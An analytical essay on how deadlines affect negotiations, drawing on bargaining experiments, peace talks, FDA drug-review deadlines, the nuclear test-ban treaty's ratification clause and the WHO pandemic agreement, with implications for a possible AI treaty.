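How the parties use their time may matter more than how much they have. *Good Things Come to Those Who Wait* (Sinaceur, Maddux and colleagues, 2013) reports a series of experiments comparing negotiations with early and late first offers. Late first offers led to more creative agreements that better met both sides' interests, because the parties exchanged more information before anyone named terms. The effect remained when the researchers controlled for the length of the negotiation. A chair with a year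 to produce a treaty might therefore do better to spend the first months on what each government needs and circulate a draft later. A short deadline encourages an earlier draft, because governments usually want to see text early when they have little time to argue over it.

### Who gains from a deadline

A deadline can also shift the terms toward one side. In Gneezy and colleagues' experiment, it helped the player who made the offers. Without a deadline, 42 percent of agreements came in the first 40 seconds. With a three-minute deadline, only 15 percent did, and players settled with an average of 39 seconds left. Proposers were holding back their last offers until the responder had little chance to bargain further, so the deadline made the negotiations longer even though the players did not need the extra time to work out a deal.

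Competition made this worse for the responders. In another version of the game, the proposer could abandon one responder, who then got nothing, and start again with a second. The responder who reached a deal got an average of 10.6 of the 25 tokens without a deadline and 8.5 with a three-minute one. Over the last five of the 25 rounds, the average with a deadline was only 7.1. With practice, players in Sutter and colleagues' game stopped refusing offers hastily, but proposers in this game seem to have learned to use the deadline better. An AI company that can choose which of two governments to deal with might gain from a deadline in much the same way, although governments have ways to pressure a company that the responders in the game lacked.

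People may also misjudge whom a deadline favors. *Myopic prediction, self-destructive secrecy, and the unexpected benefits of revealing final deadlines* (Moore, 2004) examines negotiators whose final deadline is unknown to the other side. According to the Program on Negotiation's account of this research, negotiators who revealed their deadline tended to do better, though even experienced negotiators expected that revealing it would hurt them by forcing them to concede early. If one party must stop on Friday, the talks end on Friday for both, so an opponent who knows this has a reason to concede sooner instead of bargaining at leisure.

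This conflicts with Sandholm and Vulkan's model, in which negotiators do better by hiding an early deadline. Real opponents, unlike the model's agents, also seem to worry about losing the deal. Gino and Moore, in *Effects of Revealing Final Deadlines on Negotiation Outcomes*, found that disclosure helped negotiators whether their alternatives to a deal were strong or weak. That result needs some caution. It appears to come from the same work as their 2008 paper, and Moore stated in 2024, in Many Co-Authors' *Living #140*, that Gino had conducted that study and collected and analyzed the data. Gino's co-authors began compiling such records after allegations, which she denies, of data manipulation in some of her other papers. Moore alleges no fault in the 2008 paper and links to the original data.

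Even if the finding holds, it applies to a deadline that ends the talks for both sides, and one side may lose more than the other when they end. The European Union refused to negotiate Britain's departure until Britain gave formal notice, which started a two-year countdown. Both sides knew the date, but leaving without a deal threatened Britain more, and Esade's *Tik tok tactics* describes the countdown as strengthening the EU's already strong position.

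Negotiators who can set the deadline themselves may set it badly. *Ultimatum Deadlines* analyzes offers that expire on a set date, which the recipient will reject if the time to reply is too short. A proposer who is unsure how much time the recipient needs should generally allow more, unless the uncertainty is very large. In an experiment based on this analysis, proposers tended to set deadlines that were too short. A government that sets a deadline for companies or other governments to accept its terms could easily make the same mistake, since it rarely knows how long their internal approvals take.

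### From students to states and companies

The ratio between the time allowed and the time needed might carry over from the laboratory to treaty talks, even though diplomats negotiate for far longer than 90 seconds. Pairs at Bilkent who had ten minutes and reached a deal took 395 seconds on average, so a 90-second limit gave people about 23 percent of the time they would otherwise have used. For a treaty that would take four years without a deadline, the same proportion is about 11 months. But nobody knows beforehand how long a treaty will take, so this comparison cannot settle whether a proposed date allows enough time.

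The distance between the parties is easier to observe. If the Bilkent pattern holds more widely, a tight deadline is fairly safe once positions are close but dangerous while they are far apart. That is a reason to announce a firm date late in the talks. The chemical weapons negotiators did roughly this when, after two decades of talks, they gave themselves one final year. They succeeded, although one success cannot confirm the rule.

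Laboratory deadlines are also stricter than most real ones. At Bilkent, participants who had not agreed when time ran out lost the money, whereas governments can extend the talks or sign a vaguer agreement. The failure rate of 31 percent therefore probably overstates how often a short deadline would leave governments with no agreement. Experiments in which people can only divide points also cannot measure how often negotiators would settle for a weak agreement.

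A more serious difference is that diplomats and company negotiators answer to constituents. In *Effects of Time Pressure and Accountability to Constituents on Negotiation*, Mosterd and Rutte (2000) found that people negotiating only for themselves became less competitive when time was short, but those with constituents did not respond in the same way. Karagözoğlu and Kocher cite the study as evidence that time pressure can make agreement rarer. We may therefore learn little about ministers from most of the experiments in which time pressure increased cooperation, if the participants were bargaining only for themselves.

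The stakes were also small. The Bilkent students earned an average of about 40 Turkish lira each, roughly the price of a week of lunches in the student cafeteria, and Gneezy and colleagues' pairs divided $1.25 each time. Governments and companies have much more to lose and can assign whole teams to the work, which should reduce careless errors. But near the end of a conference, a few tired people may have to settle the last disputed sentences overnight. The experiments probably resemble that final night more closely than the years of negotiation before it.

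Some negotiators may eventually hand part of the work to AI, which can also have trouble with deadlines. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of AI agents negotiate a job contract within four to six minutes. Agents running on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-chat-latest, reached a deal in only 4 percent of negotiations when they were told the time limit only at the start. They reached a deal in 32 percent when they were also told the remaining time at every turn, and in at least 98 percent when the limit was a number of turns instead of minutes. The agents could evidently negotiate but did not keep track of time. Results varied widely between models, all now older than the best available, and the study had no human comparison group.

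Finally, the money to be divided at Bilkent, like the lottery tickets in Roth and colleagues' experiments, kept its full value until the deadline, whereas delay in talks about AI can make some restrictions unachievable. Karagözoğlu and Kocher cite an experiment by Güth and colleagues (2005) in which people agreed earlier when the sum shrank over time, so a visible loss from delay may partly substitute for a deadline. Researchers at the University of Texas at Dallas and elsewhere have registered an experiment, *Bargaining and Deadlines*, which varies both the cost of delay and whether the parties know exactly when time will run out. But a shrinking sum hurts both players, whereas a government whose AI companies are pulling ahead may expect better terms next year and have little reason to hurry.

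## Whether agreements made in haste are worse

Delay usually has drawbacks for negotiators, but it can also improve the agreement they reach. When holding out has drawbacks for a party, its willingness to do so reveals something about what it knows. Damiano, Li and Suen (2011) used this idea in *Optimal deadlines for agreements* to work out how long a deadline should be.

One example is a young industry in which two leading firms need a common technical standard. Each firm earns more if its own standard wins, and each knows the weaknesses of its own standard better than its rival does. The firms cannot pay each other to give way. If they still disagree at the deadline, a coin toss decides.

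Suppose a good standard is worth 10 to each firm, a weak one is worth 4, and a firm gains another 3 when its own standard wins. At most one of the standards is good. If one is good and both firms knew which, they would both choose it, because 10 is more than the 7 a firm would get from its own weak standard. If both are weak, each firm prefers its own, which gives it 7 instead of 4, so sharing information would not end the dispute.

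A firm with a weak standard does not know whether its rival's is any better. Let γ be the chance, in its view, that the rival's standard is weak too. Adopting the rival's standard is then worth 10(1 − γ) + 4γ on average, so the firm prefers its own whenever

γ > 1 − b/(H − L)

where H is the value of a good standard, L the value of a weak one and b the extra gain from winning. With these numbers the threshold is one half. A firm that puts the chance at 70 percent will insist on its own weak standard. If the firms had to decide today they would toss the coin, and even when one standard was good they would end up with the weak one half the time.

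Delay helps because a firm with a good standard has more to gain from winning, so it never gives way. A firm with a weak standard sometimes does, to stop paying for the delay. The longer a rival holds out, the more likely it is that the rival's standard is good. If a weak rival would have given way by now with probability q, the firm's estimate falls from γ to

γ(1 − q) / (γ(1 − q) + 1 − γ)

If the estimate starts at 70 percent, it falls to one half when q is about 57 percent. Once the estimate is below one half, a firm with a weak standard will give way at the deadline, and the firms will adopt the good standard if there is one.

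With too little time, both firms hold out until the deadline and settle the matter by coin toss anyway, so waiting leaves them worse off. Adding only a little time makes this deadlock worse. With enough time, weak firms give way gradually, stop conceding as the deadline approaches, and then give way at the last moment. Damiano and colleagues call that pause stalling. It wastes some time, but the firms still reach the right decision, so the best deadline is the shortest one that lets them do so.

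That advice applies only when the initial conflict is intermediate. If a firm with a weak standard initially thinks its rival's is probably good, it gives way at once and nobody needs to wait. If the firm is nearly sure that both standards are weak, the dispute is mostly about who gains, and the firms do better to toss the coin immediately. A chair may find it hard to tell whether the parties have had enough time, because stalling and deadlock look the same until the final moment, with nobody conceding.

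Damiano and colleagues mention a rule of roughly this kind in Virginia's divorce law, which required couples to live apart for a year if they were contesting arrangements for a child, but only six months if they were not. The model fits treaty talks less well, because governments can trade concessions and usually get no agreement, rather than a coin toss, if they miss a deadline. For AI, the model is probably most useful where the dispute is partly about facts, such as whether a proposed safety test works, because extra time reveals less when governments just want different things.

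### Sixty-eight peace talks

Pinfari made the broadest comparison of hurried and unhurried talks between governments and armed groups. He examined 68 episodes of negotiation in territorial conflicts between 1990 and 2005, including talks that failed, and scored each from 0 to 1 on several features.

Pinfari scored two kinds of time pressure separately. One came from events outside the negotiators' control, such as an election or the end of a ceasefire. The other came from "artificial" deadlines, which included target dates, summits held in another country, and offers that would soon expire. Breadth measured how much of the dispute an agreement covered. A failed negotiation scored 0, a bare ceasefire scored below 0.5, and a full settlement scored near 1. Durability measured whether the agreement stayed in place and violence did not resume. An agreement that collapsed within a year scored 0,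 and one that held for five years scored 1.

He then looked for combinations of conditions that went with good outcomes, using a method called fuzzy-set analysis. It rates each combination by its consistency:

consistency = Σ min(x, y) / Σ x

Here x is how well an episode fits the combination, and y is its score on the outcome. Consistency is 1 when y is at least as large as x for every episode.

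Broad agreements came about under both high and low time pressure. One combination was high time pressure plus a "mutually hurting stalemate", in which both sides are suffering and neither expects to win by fighting (consistency 0.79). Another was low time pressure plus strong outside intervention (0.77). For durable agreements, the only combination in Pinfari's main analysis that included time pressure as a factor was low time pressure in a less intense conflict (0.80).

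The pattern was stronger in complex talks. Among the 43 episodes with a hurting stalemate, durable agreements followed most consistently when there were no deadlines and either many disputed issues (consistency 1.00) or complicated decision-making on each side (0.98). This fits the laboratory evidence that hurried negotiators can miss trades between issues.

Other results from the same analysis weaken the conclusion. Some combinations of conditions that included artificial deadlines were also associated with durable agreements, at consistencies between 0.85 and 0.91. When Pinfari simplified the analysis as far as possible, time pressure dropped out and only the measures of complexity remained, so he calls the effect of time pressure real but secondary. The pattern seemed to reverse in intense conflicts with strong outside intervention, where artificial deadlines were associated with durable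 agreements, but this finding is based on only 20 episodes.

His measure of time pressure is also rough. Thirty-nine of the 68 negotiations took place at summits in other countries, while only 15 involved the direct use of target dates. He counted any negotiation at a summit abroad as high-pressure, even if nobody there was in much of a hurry. His results may therefore reflect the effects of summits as much as those of deadlines.

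An agreement can also last without being good. Senegal and separatists in its southern region of Casamance negotiated their 2004 agreement without deadlines, and Pinfari considers it fairly durable. But it gave the region almost no new powers, and the rebels signed partly because they had lost outside support and popular leaders. Pinfari does not credit the slow pace with the success, because earlier talks in Casamance also had no deadlines and failed.

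### Bougainville, Dayton and Camp David

Bougainville, an island in Papua New Guinea, is a better example of what unhurried talks can do. A revolt began there in 1988, fed by a dispute over copper mining revenue. By the mid-1990s the islanders were divided among rebels, a transitional government that worked with the national authorities, local militias and others. Peace talks had repeatedly failed, and in June 1997 islanders told New Zealand's diplomats that they had not had enough time at earlier meetings to settle the differences among themselves.

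New Zealand responded by inviting the islanders to meet without the national government and, in its foreign minister's words, "without time constraints". More than 70 leaders spent two weeks in July at Burnham, a New Zealand military base. They set a date for talks with the government, in early October, only after agreeing on a common position. Those talks produced a truce within ten days, and a full peace agreement followed in 2001.

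The absence of a deadline seems to have helped by letting one side work out what it wanted before facing the other. But much else had changed by July 1997. Earlier that year, Prime Minister Julius Chan had hired a British military company, Sandline, to help win the war. The army refused to cooperate, riots broke out, the government cancelled the contract, and Chan lost his seat in parliament. His successor wanted peace talks, and few people still believed that the government could win. A similar meeting of islanders in Australia in 1995 had come to nothing after government troops fired on rebel delegates returning home, which more time would not have prevented.

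The 1995 talks in Dayton, Ohio, ended the war in Bosnia under severe time pressure. The 2000 talks between Israel and the Palestinians at Camp David failed under much the same conditions. Both followed a model that President Carter had used at Camp David in 1978, in which American mediators kept the delegations together and away from the press, set no formal closing date, and then pushed very hard in the final days. Richard Holbrooke, who designed the Dayton talks, had studied the 1978 negotiations and consulted Carter about them.

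Pinfari scored the two summits as follows:

| | Dayton, 1995 | Camp David, 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial deadlines | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Outside intervention | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Number of disputed issues | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Complexity of decision-making | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Hurting stalemate | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Breadth of agreement | 1.0 | 0 |
| Durability | 1.0 | No agreement |

By these scores, Dayton was the more complicated negotiation, with three governments and several Bosnian factions, so it should have been the one that failed if time pressure did most harm in complex talks. The clearest difference is in the stalemate. In the late summer of 1995, NATO and Croatian forces cut the territory held by the Bosnian Serbs to less than half the country, and a general ceasefire took effect in October. Two earlier peace plans had failed in 1993, when each side could still hope to win a larger share by fighting.

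The mediators were also less well prepared in 2000. The American team arrived at Camp David without a draft to present to the parties and, according to a Palestinian account cited by Pinfari, learned the Palestinian position only during the talks. A deadline can push people to choose between options they already understand, but it leaves little time to find out what the options are. Pinfari concludes that time pressure works in talks of this kind only when mediators apply it to a limited deadlock. Galbraith similarly advises negotiators facing complex issues to be wary of setting a deadline too early.

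Bosnia has not returned to war since the Dayton agreement, which is strong evidence that a hurried agreement can last. It does not show that the hurry was harmless, because NATO sent troops to enforce the agreement, and they could have kept the peace even if the text was badly written. An AI agreement would be unlikely to have comparable enforcement.

### Hard conflicts and hurried talks

Comparisons like Pinfari's are subject to selection bias, because mediators do not impose deadlines at random. He cites earlier research suggesting that mediators are more likely to use time pressure when agreement looks unlikely, for example because the parties refuse to compromise. If so, hurried agreements would break down more often even if haste did no damage.

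His published scores for the Yugoslav wars and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict show how this could happen. Counting an episode as hurried if its combined time-pressure score is above 0.5, and an agreement as durable if it scores above 0.5 on that measure, gives these results:

| Durable agreements | Hurried talks | Unhurried talks |
|---|---|---|
| Yugoslav wars | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Israeli–Palestinian conflict | 3 of 7 | 0 of 1 |
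| Both together | 5 of 9 (56%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |

Unhurried talks did no better than hurried talks in either set of conflicts. They look better in the combined totals because most of the hurried agreements came from the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, where agreements of both kinds tended to fail. A gap in the totals can therefore appear without haste causing it, but these numbers are far too small to show that haste is harmless.

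Pinfari partly guards against this by accounting for how intense the conflict was, whether there was a stalemate and how strongly outsiders intervened. But those scores cannot measure everything that makes a conflict hard to settle, and 68 episodes were too few to separate many conditions at once. Selection could also bias the comparison the other way. A mediator may set a deadline only once a deal is close, as the chemical weapons negotiators roughly did, which would make deadlines look better than they are.

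Elections offer a fairer test because their dates usually have little to do with how hard a conflict is to settle. Researchers could compare talks held just before a scheduled election with other talks. But only 14 of Pinfari's episodes took place with an election pending, too few to support much of a conclusion.

Even if mediators chose deadlines at random, there would be another difficulty. Failed talks produce no agreement to score for durability, so Pinfari had to leave them out of that part of the analysis. A deadline can therefore lower the average durability of agreements just by adding weak ones that would not otherwise have existed. Suppose that in ten conflicts without a deadline, the parties would reach four agreements, three of which would last. With a deadline they reach eight, and four last. The share that lasts falls from 75 to 50 percent, even though one more conflict ends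 in a lasting agreement.

Whether those extra agreements are worth having depends on what happens when they fail. A short truce may save lives, or it may give both sides time to rearm. A weak AI agreement could be a first step that governments later strengthen, or it could let them claim to have dealt with the problem. Peace deals generally take effect soon after signing, so they are a poor guide to treaties that governments sign but never bring into force, such as the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

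### Officials working to a deadline

Legislatures and government agencies make far more decisions than peace mediators do, and they keep better records. Farber (2017), in *Racing the clock*, reviewed deadlines in lawmaking, from agency rules to international negotiations. He found that deadlines often speed decisions up only modestly, and perhaps sometimes not at all, and that they can make decisions worse. They can also encourage brinkmanship when missing the date would have drastic consequences. Farber calls the case for deadlines, if there is one, "an uneasy one".

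Kamin (2017), in *Legislating crisis*, is more favorable to deadlines in the US Congress that threaten a crisis. Such deadlines can help legislators coordinate negotiations and enforce deals, and they let Congress leave some details of a law open when settling everything in advance would be impractical. Kamin argues that a crisis may be better than the realistic alternative, which could be no action at all. This is compatible with Farber's finding that hurried decisions can be worse, because Farber asks about the quality of decisions and Kamin asks whether Congress would otherwise act.

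The most detailed evidence on quality comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the agency, which in return promises to review 90 percent of new drugs by a set deadline. For priority drugs, the deadline was originally six months after submission. For ordinary drugs it was twelve months, shortened to ten after 1997. The FDA risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed its targets.

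According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, average FDA review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. The deadlines don't account for the whole drop, because the fees also paid for more reviewers.

In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) used records of 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 to show that the deadlines changed the FDA's timing. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, the approval rate among those still under review was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month it had fallen to about a twelfth of that peak. There was no such peak before 1992. For ordinary drugs the rate peaked in the twelfth month, and when the deadline moved to ten months, the rate in the tenth month rose sharply. It is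 hard to think of another cause for this besides the deadline.

The evidence on safety has been more contested. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, and two colleagues first published it in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. They reported that 14 percent of drugs approved close to the deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3 percent of other drugs. A severe problem meant withdrawal from the market or a new "black box" warning on the drug's label.

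The FDA replied that the data contained mistakes, and Carpenter agreed that there were some. He admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings but said that many were also missing from the FDA's own records. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, after correction, 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline had severe problems, compared with 5 percent of the 226 others. The near-deadline rate was three times as high, down from nearly five times before the correction. About 13 of the near-deadline drugs had severe problems, whereas about four would have if they had been as safe as the rest.

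The 2012 study extended the analysis to 337 drugs and accounted for the disease each drug treated, whether the drug was a priority, how many similar drugs already existed and how experienced the company was. Drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline still had 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The withdrawal figure is probably less reliable because withdrawals are rare.

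Selection could still explain part of the gap. Some drugs take longer to review because the evidence on them is unclear. A deadline may move their approval from the sixteenth month to, say, the tenth, and they might have caused trouble whenever the FDA approved them. Carpenter and colleagues therefore also compared near-deadline drugs with drugs that the FDA had approved after similar review times before deadlines existed, and found much the same result. This makes it less likely that the gap exists simply because riskier drugs take longer to review. It does not rule out selection, because the deadline itself changes which drugs finish in those months.

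Even if haste caused the whole difference, the deadlines might have done more good than harm, because patients also suffer while they wait for a useful drug, as Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge. Deadlines could also be moved instead of abolished. In *The Downside of Deadlines*, Carpenter and Grimmer (2009) modeled an official working to a fixed date and found that deadlines speed decisions but that their effect on behavior is highly non-linear, so moving a date by a few months could matter a great deal in some cases and hardly at all in others.

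The drug evidence concerns the quality of checking rather than bargaining, because FDA reviewers don't negotiate with an opponent. Using data from the FDA's advisory committees, Carpenter and colleagues suggest that haste causes problems mainly in the last stage of review, when officials have largely decided to approve a drug but still have to settle the wording of its label and the plans for managing its risks. Negotiators of a law or treaty often reach a similar stage, when they have agreed on the main principles but still have to write the definitions and exceptions. They could set their deadline for the principles and allow separate time afterward to check the text.

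## Two treaties with a completion date: the nuclear test ban and the pandemic agreement

Negotiators short of time can sometimes finish a text by putting off their hardest dispute, as happened in different ways with two global treaties. Governments completed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, by its target date in September 1996. They adopted the World Health Organization (WHO) Pandemic Agreement, meant to prepare countries for the next pandemic, in May 2025, a year late. As of December 2026, neither treaty is in force.

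### An expiring treaty as bargaining power

The pressure to finish the test ban came partly from the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The NPT recognizes the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear powers, while all other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the five promised to pursue disarmament, and many other members saw a test ban as the first proof that the five meant it. The NPT took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years, so its members had to decide in 1995 how long to extend it.

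Most of the nuclear powers and their allies wanted to make the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent. Hardly anyone wanted it to lapse, so the other members' bargaining power came from a milder threat, which was to extend it for only another 10 or 25 years and demand more disarmament before the next extension.

Talks on the test ban opened in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament, which meets in Geneva and decides by consensus. Non-aligned countries wanted a treaty by April 1995, when the NPT conference would begin. According to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995), they feared that the nuclear powers would feel less pressure once the NPT was extended, and that changes of government in France, the United States or Russia could then wreck the talks.

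Johnson's *Unfinished Business* (2009) gives a detailed history of what followed. She had campaigned for a test ban at Greenpeace before reporting on the talks from Geneva, so she is not neutral about the outcome, but she interviewed ambassadors from several sides. The first chairman, Marín Bosch of Mexico, planned to present a clean draft in mid-1994 to speed up the talks. France wanted to postpone major decisions until after its presidential election in May 1995, and its ambassador threatened to leave the talks if the draft appeared. Britain and China objected too. Marín Bosch dropped the plan, and delegates got a 93-page compilation of competing proposals instead.

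After that, most delegations worked toward September 1996, a date the US Congress had written into a 1992 law suspending American tests. China had publicly committed to a treaty "no later than 1996", but its delegates often repeated the phrase to make clear that they also meant no earlier than 1996.

The upcoming NPT conference still prompted some concessions. In January 1995 the United States dropped a proposal that would have let countries leave the test ban easily after ten years. On April 6, at the last Geneva session before the conference, Britain and France gave up their demand for an exception allowing occasional safety tests of their weapons.

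On May 11, the NPT's members made the treaty permanent without a vote, as part of a package that included a political commitment to complete the test ban "no later than 1996" (text reproduced by the nonprofit NTI). Four days later China carried out a nuclear test. It had planned the test for early May but waited until the conference ended, reportedly because the other nuclear powers urged it to. In June President Jacques Chirac announced that France would conduct up to eight tests. Iran's ambassador remarked that the wish to extend the NPT had restrained the nuclear powers more than their own testing moratoriums had.

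The non-nuclear countries had given up a threat in return for the nuclear powers' promise to finish a treaty. The nuclear powers kept that promise, though two of them tested weapons first. Both wanted to complete their test programs before a ban took effect, so the approaching date probably encouraged some of the testing that the negotiators were trying to stop.

Missing the earlier date also seems to have made the treaty stricter. In 1994 many non-nuclear countries would have accepted a ban with an exception for very small explosions if that had secured a treaty before the NPT conference. By mid-1995 they were too angry to accept such an exception. Public protest over the French tests helped push President Clinton to support a ban on explosions of any size, and France took the same position. The stricter outcome was partly luck, since supporters of a strong treaty could not have counted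 on France to provoke the protests.

### The ratification clause

In January 1996 the draft still contained 1,200 brackets around disputed language and punctuation, according to the Acronym Institute. One of the hardest questions was which countries had to ratify the treaty before it could enter into force. The negotiators had listed the options but made little progress toward choosing one, because most assumed they would easily agree near the end of the talks.

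China, Russia and Britain wanted to be sure the treaty would bind India, Israel and Pakistan, which had nuclear capabilities and had never joined the NPT. India objected to a ban that let the five recognized nuclear powers keep their arsenals, and proposed that the treaty take effect only after its members had committed to eliminating all nuclear weapons within ten years.

The new chairman, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, aimed to finish by June 28. In a draft issued a month before that date, he listed 37 countries that would host important parts of the treaty's monitoring network, and all 37 would have to ratify the treaty. He later said he had intended the list as a placeholder. But Russia declared itself satisfied, China and Pakistan quickly agreed, and India withdrew its monitoring stations.

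On June 20, with eight days left, Ramaker tried a more flexible formula. If some of the listed countries had still not ratified after five years, the treaty would start 180 days later as long as at least 75 countries had ratified it. Any of those countries could first ask for a conference, which would decide by a two-thirds majority. This came close to a long-stop date, a latest date on which rules begin even if the preferred condition is not met. Under this formula, the treaty could have entered into force in March 2002.

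Johnson thinks a version of this might have succeeded if Ramaker had put it in his earlier draft. By late June the delegates were tired and quarreling, and China, Russia, Britain and Pakistan rejected it. On June 28 the White House promised a group of scientists and former officials that Clinton would seek a looser clause. Britain also told its ambassador to be more flexible, but too late to matter. Ramaker's final list named 44 countries, all members of the Geneva conference with nuclear power or research reactors, and every one had to ratify.

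Johnson concludes that the main justification for this clause was the hurry to meet the September 1996 deadline. The late change in British instructions supports her conclusion, because even a few more weeks might have produced a different clause. A former US official also recalled a Russian memo suggesting that the five nuclear powers could make a treaty among themselves if Geneva failed. If the official was right, Russia could have accepted a treaty that did not depend on India, but Ramaker did not know this and had little time to find out.

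However, the negotiators had already had 30 months and had spent little of that time trying to resolve this question. With a later date, they might have neglected it for longer. The deadline also wasn't equally firm for everyone. The United States first opposed any changes to the June 28 text, then agreed to reopen it because China objected to the voting rule for on-site inspections, but nobody reopened it for India.

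India blocked the treaty in August. On August 30 its ambassador, Shah, told reporters that measures like the test ban distracted from eliminating nuclear weapons (United Nations briefing note, 1996). Ramaker had argued that the draft went as far as anyone could negotiate (United Nations, *Chairman of Negotiating Group Regrets Lack of Consensus on Draft CTBT*, 1996).

India also blocked the conference from sending a report to the UN General Assembly, even a procedural one that left out the treaty. At the end of the last meeting, during a speech of thanks, Belgium's ambassador asked for the draft to become an official conference document, and the president agreed before anyone could object. Australia took that document to the General Assembly, which does not need consensus. The Assembly adopted the treaty on September 10 by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions.

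The vote adopted the text despite India's objection, but India could still prevent the treaty from entering into force. India's ambassador told the Assembly that the treaty would never enter into force with this clause in it, and so far it has not. Of the 44 countries that must ratify, ADST (2016) listed eight that had not: China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States, which had signed, and India, North Korea and Pakistan, which had not. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, bringing the total to nine.

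Support elsewhere is very broad. Tonga became the 179th country to ratify in July 2026, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026). That would have been enough to satisfy several of the proposals made during the talks:

| Proposed by | Ratifications needed | Enough by 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Any 30 countries | Yes |
| Australia and Indonesia | Any 60 | Yes |
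| India, in August 1996 | Any 65 | Yes |
| Sweden | 40, including the five nuclear powers | No |
| The final treaty | All 44 named countries | No |

The comparison is a little too simple, because some countries might have hesitated to ratify if the treaty would have bound them at once. The row for Sweden also shows that leaving out India, Israel and Pakistan would not have been enough. China and the United States have never ratified, so any clause that required all five nuclear powers to ratify would still have failed.

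If the test ban treaty had required only a set number of ratifications, it would have come into force, but probably without binding the countries with the largest arsenals. Some of them might have joined later, or ratified in time to avoid being left out, as the United States did with the chemical weapons treaty. Negotiators of an AI treaty would have much the same choice. Requiring ratification by both the United States and China would let either country delay the treaty indefinitely, but if it could start without them, it might not cover the companies that build the most capable models.

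### What the test ban achieved anyway

Supporters reply that the treaty works even though it is not in force. *30 years later* (2026), published by IPPNW, an international doctors' movement against nuclear weapons, describes it as still functioning because all its signatories comply. Only India and Pakistan, in 1998, and North Korea, between 2006 and 2017, have openly tested nuclear weapons since the treaty opened for signature, and none of the three has signed it.

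It is hard to say how much of this restraint came from the treaty. The United States had stopped testing in 1992, before the talks began. The evidence that the treaty mattered is stronger for China, which carried out its last announced test on July 29, 1996, just as the Geneva conference resumed work on the nearly finished text, and began a moratorium the next day. Without a treaty about to open for signature, China might well have continued testing.

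The monitoring network is easier to credit to the treaty. It detects explosions with seismic, underwater-sound, low-frequency-sound and radioactivity sensors around the world. The network was only about 60 percent complete when North Korea tested a small weapon in 2006, but 20 stations detected the test. In November 2026, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in an inspection exercise in Namibia, according to Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). But members cannot demand a real on-site inspection until the treaty enters into force.

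That gap matters more now than it did a few years ago. In late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing, and President Trump accused Russia and China of testing already, which they deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). An inspection might help settle such an accusation. In August, The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reported that funding problems also threaten the monitoring work.

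The 1996 deadline led governments to agree on a clear rule and a way to verify compliance, and they built most of the verification system without waiting for the treaty to enter into force. But the treaty is still not legally binding, and a legal obligation may matter most when a major power is tempted to test again.

### The pandemic agreement

The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states make decisions, agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty and set a deadline of May 2024. COVID-19 was still spreading, and governments hoped to finish while they still remembered how badly they had cooperated. They missed the deadline, and the Assembly extended it by up to a year.

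The main obstacle was a proposed exchange called the pathogen access and benefit-sharing system. Countries where a dangerous pathogen appears would quickly share samples and genetic data. In return, companies that used this material would provide WHO with some of the resulting vaccines, drugs and tests for countries that needed them.

The extra year changed little on this point, as the draft of April 2024 and the 2025 text both put off much the same dispute until May 2026. The draft would have given WHO 20 percent of production during a pandemic, half as a donation and half at affordable prices. It left the detailed rules to a separate binding instrument, due to operate by the end of May 2026. The 2025 text made 20 percent a target, with at least 10 percent donated, and left the detailed rules to an annex due at the Assembly that month.

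Governments did use the year to settle other matters, agreeing, for example, that transfers of technology to poorer countries would be willing and on mutually agreed terms. They also kept negotiating after the United States left the talks in January 2025. A committee approved the agreement by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*, and the full Assembly adopted it on May 20, 2025. Missing the first deadline seems to have been worthwhile if the alternative was no agreement, although the extra time did not solve the hardest problem.

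A new working group then had less than a year to write the annex. In March 2026 it extended its talks to late April, and on May 1 it announced that it needed more time, as WHO (2026) reported. The Assembly then gave it up to another year. The annex was due at the May 2027 Assembly, or at a special session in 2026 if the group finished early, according to the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries.

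Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026), writing for the same group in *WHA79*, attribute the delay largely to wealthy countries' reluctance to require a binding contract when a company obtains a pathogen or its genetic data, though those countries would probably explain it differently. African countries want to go further. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, describes their "federated model", under which countries or regional bodies would keep the samples and data. A manufacturer would need both an access agreement with them and a benefit-sharing contract with WHO.

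Delegates disagree about whether the delay is harmful. At the September 2026 round, several told Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO*, that there was no reason to rush with so much at stake. That same month, Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) carried a warning about delay from one of the agreement's original negotiators. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told the November round that negotiators needed only a system that worked and that they could improve with experience, not a perfect one for all time.

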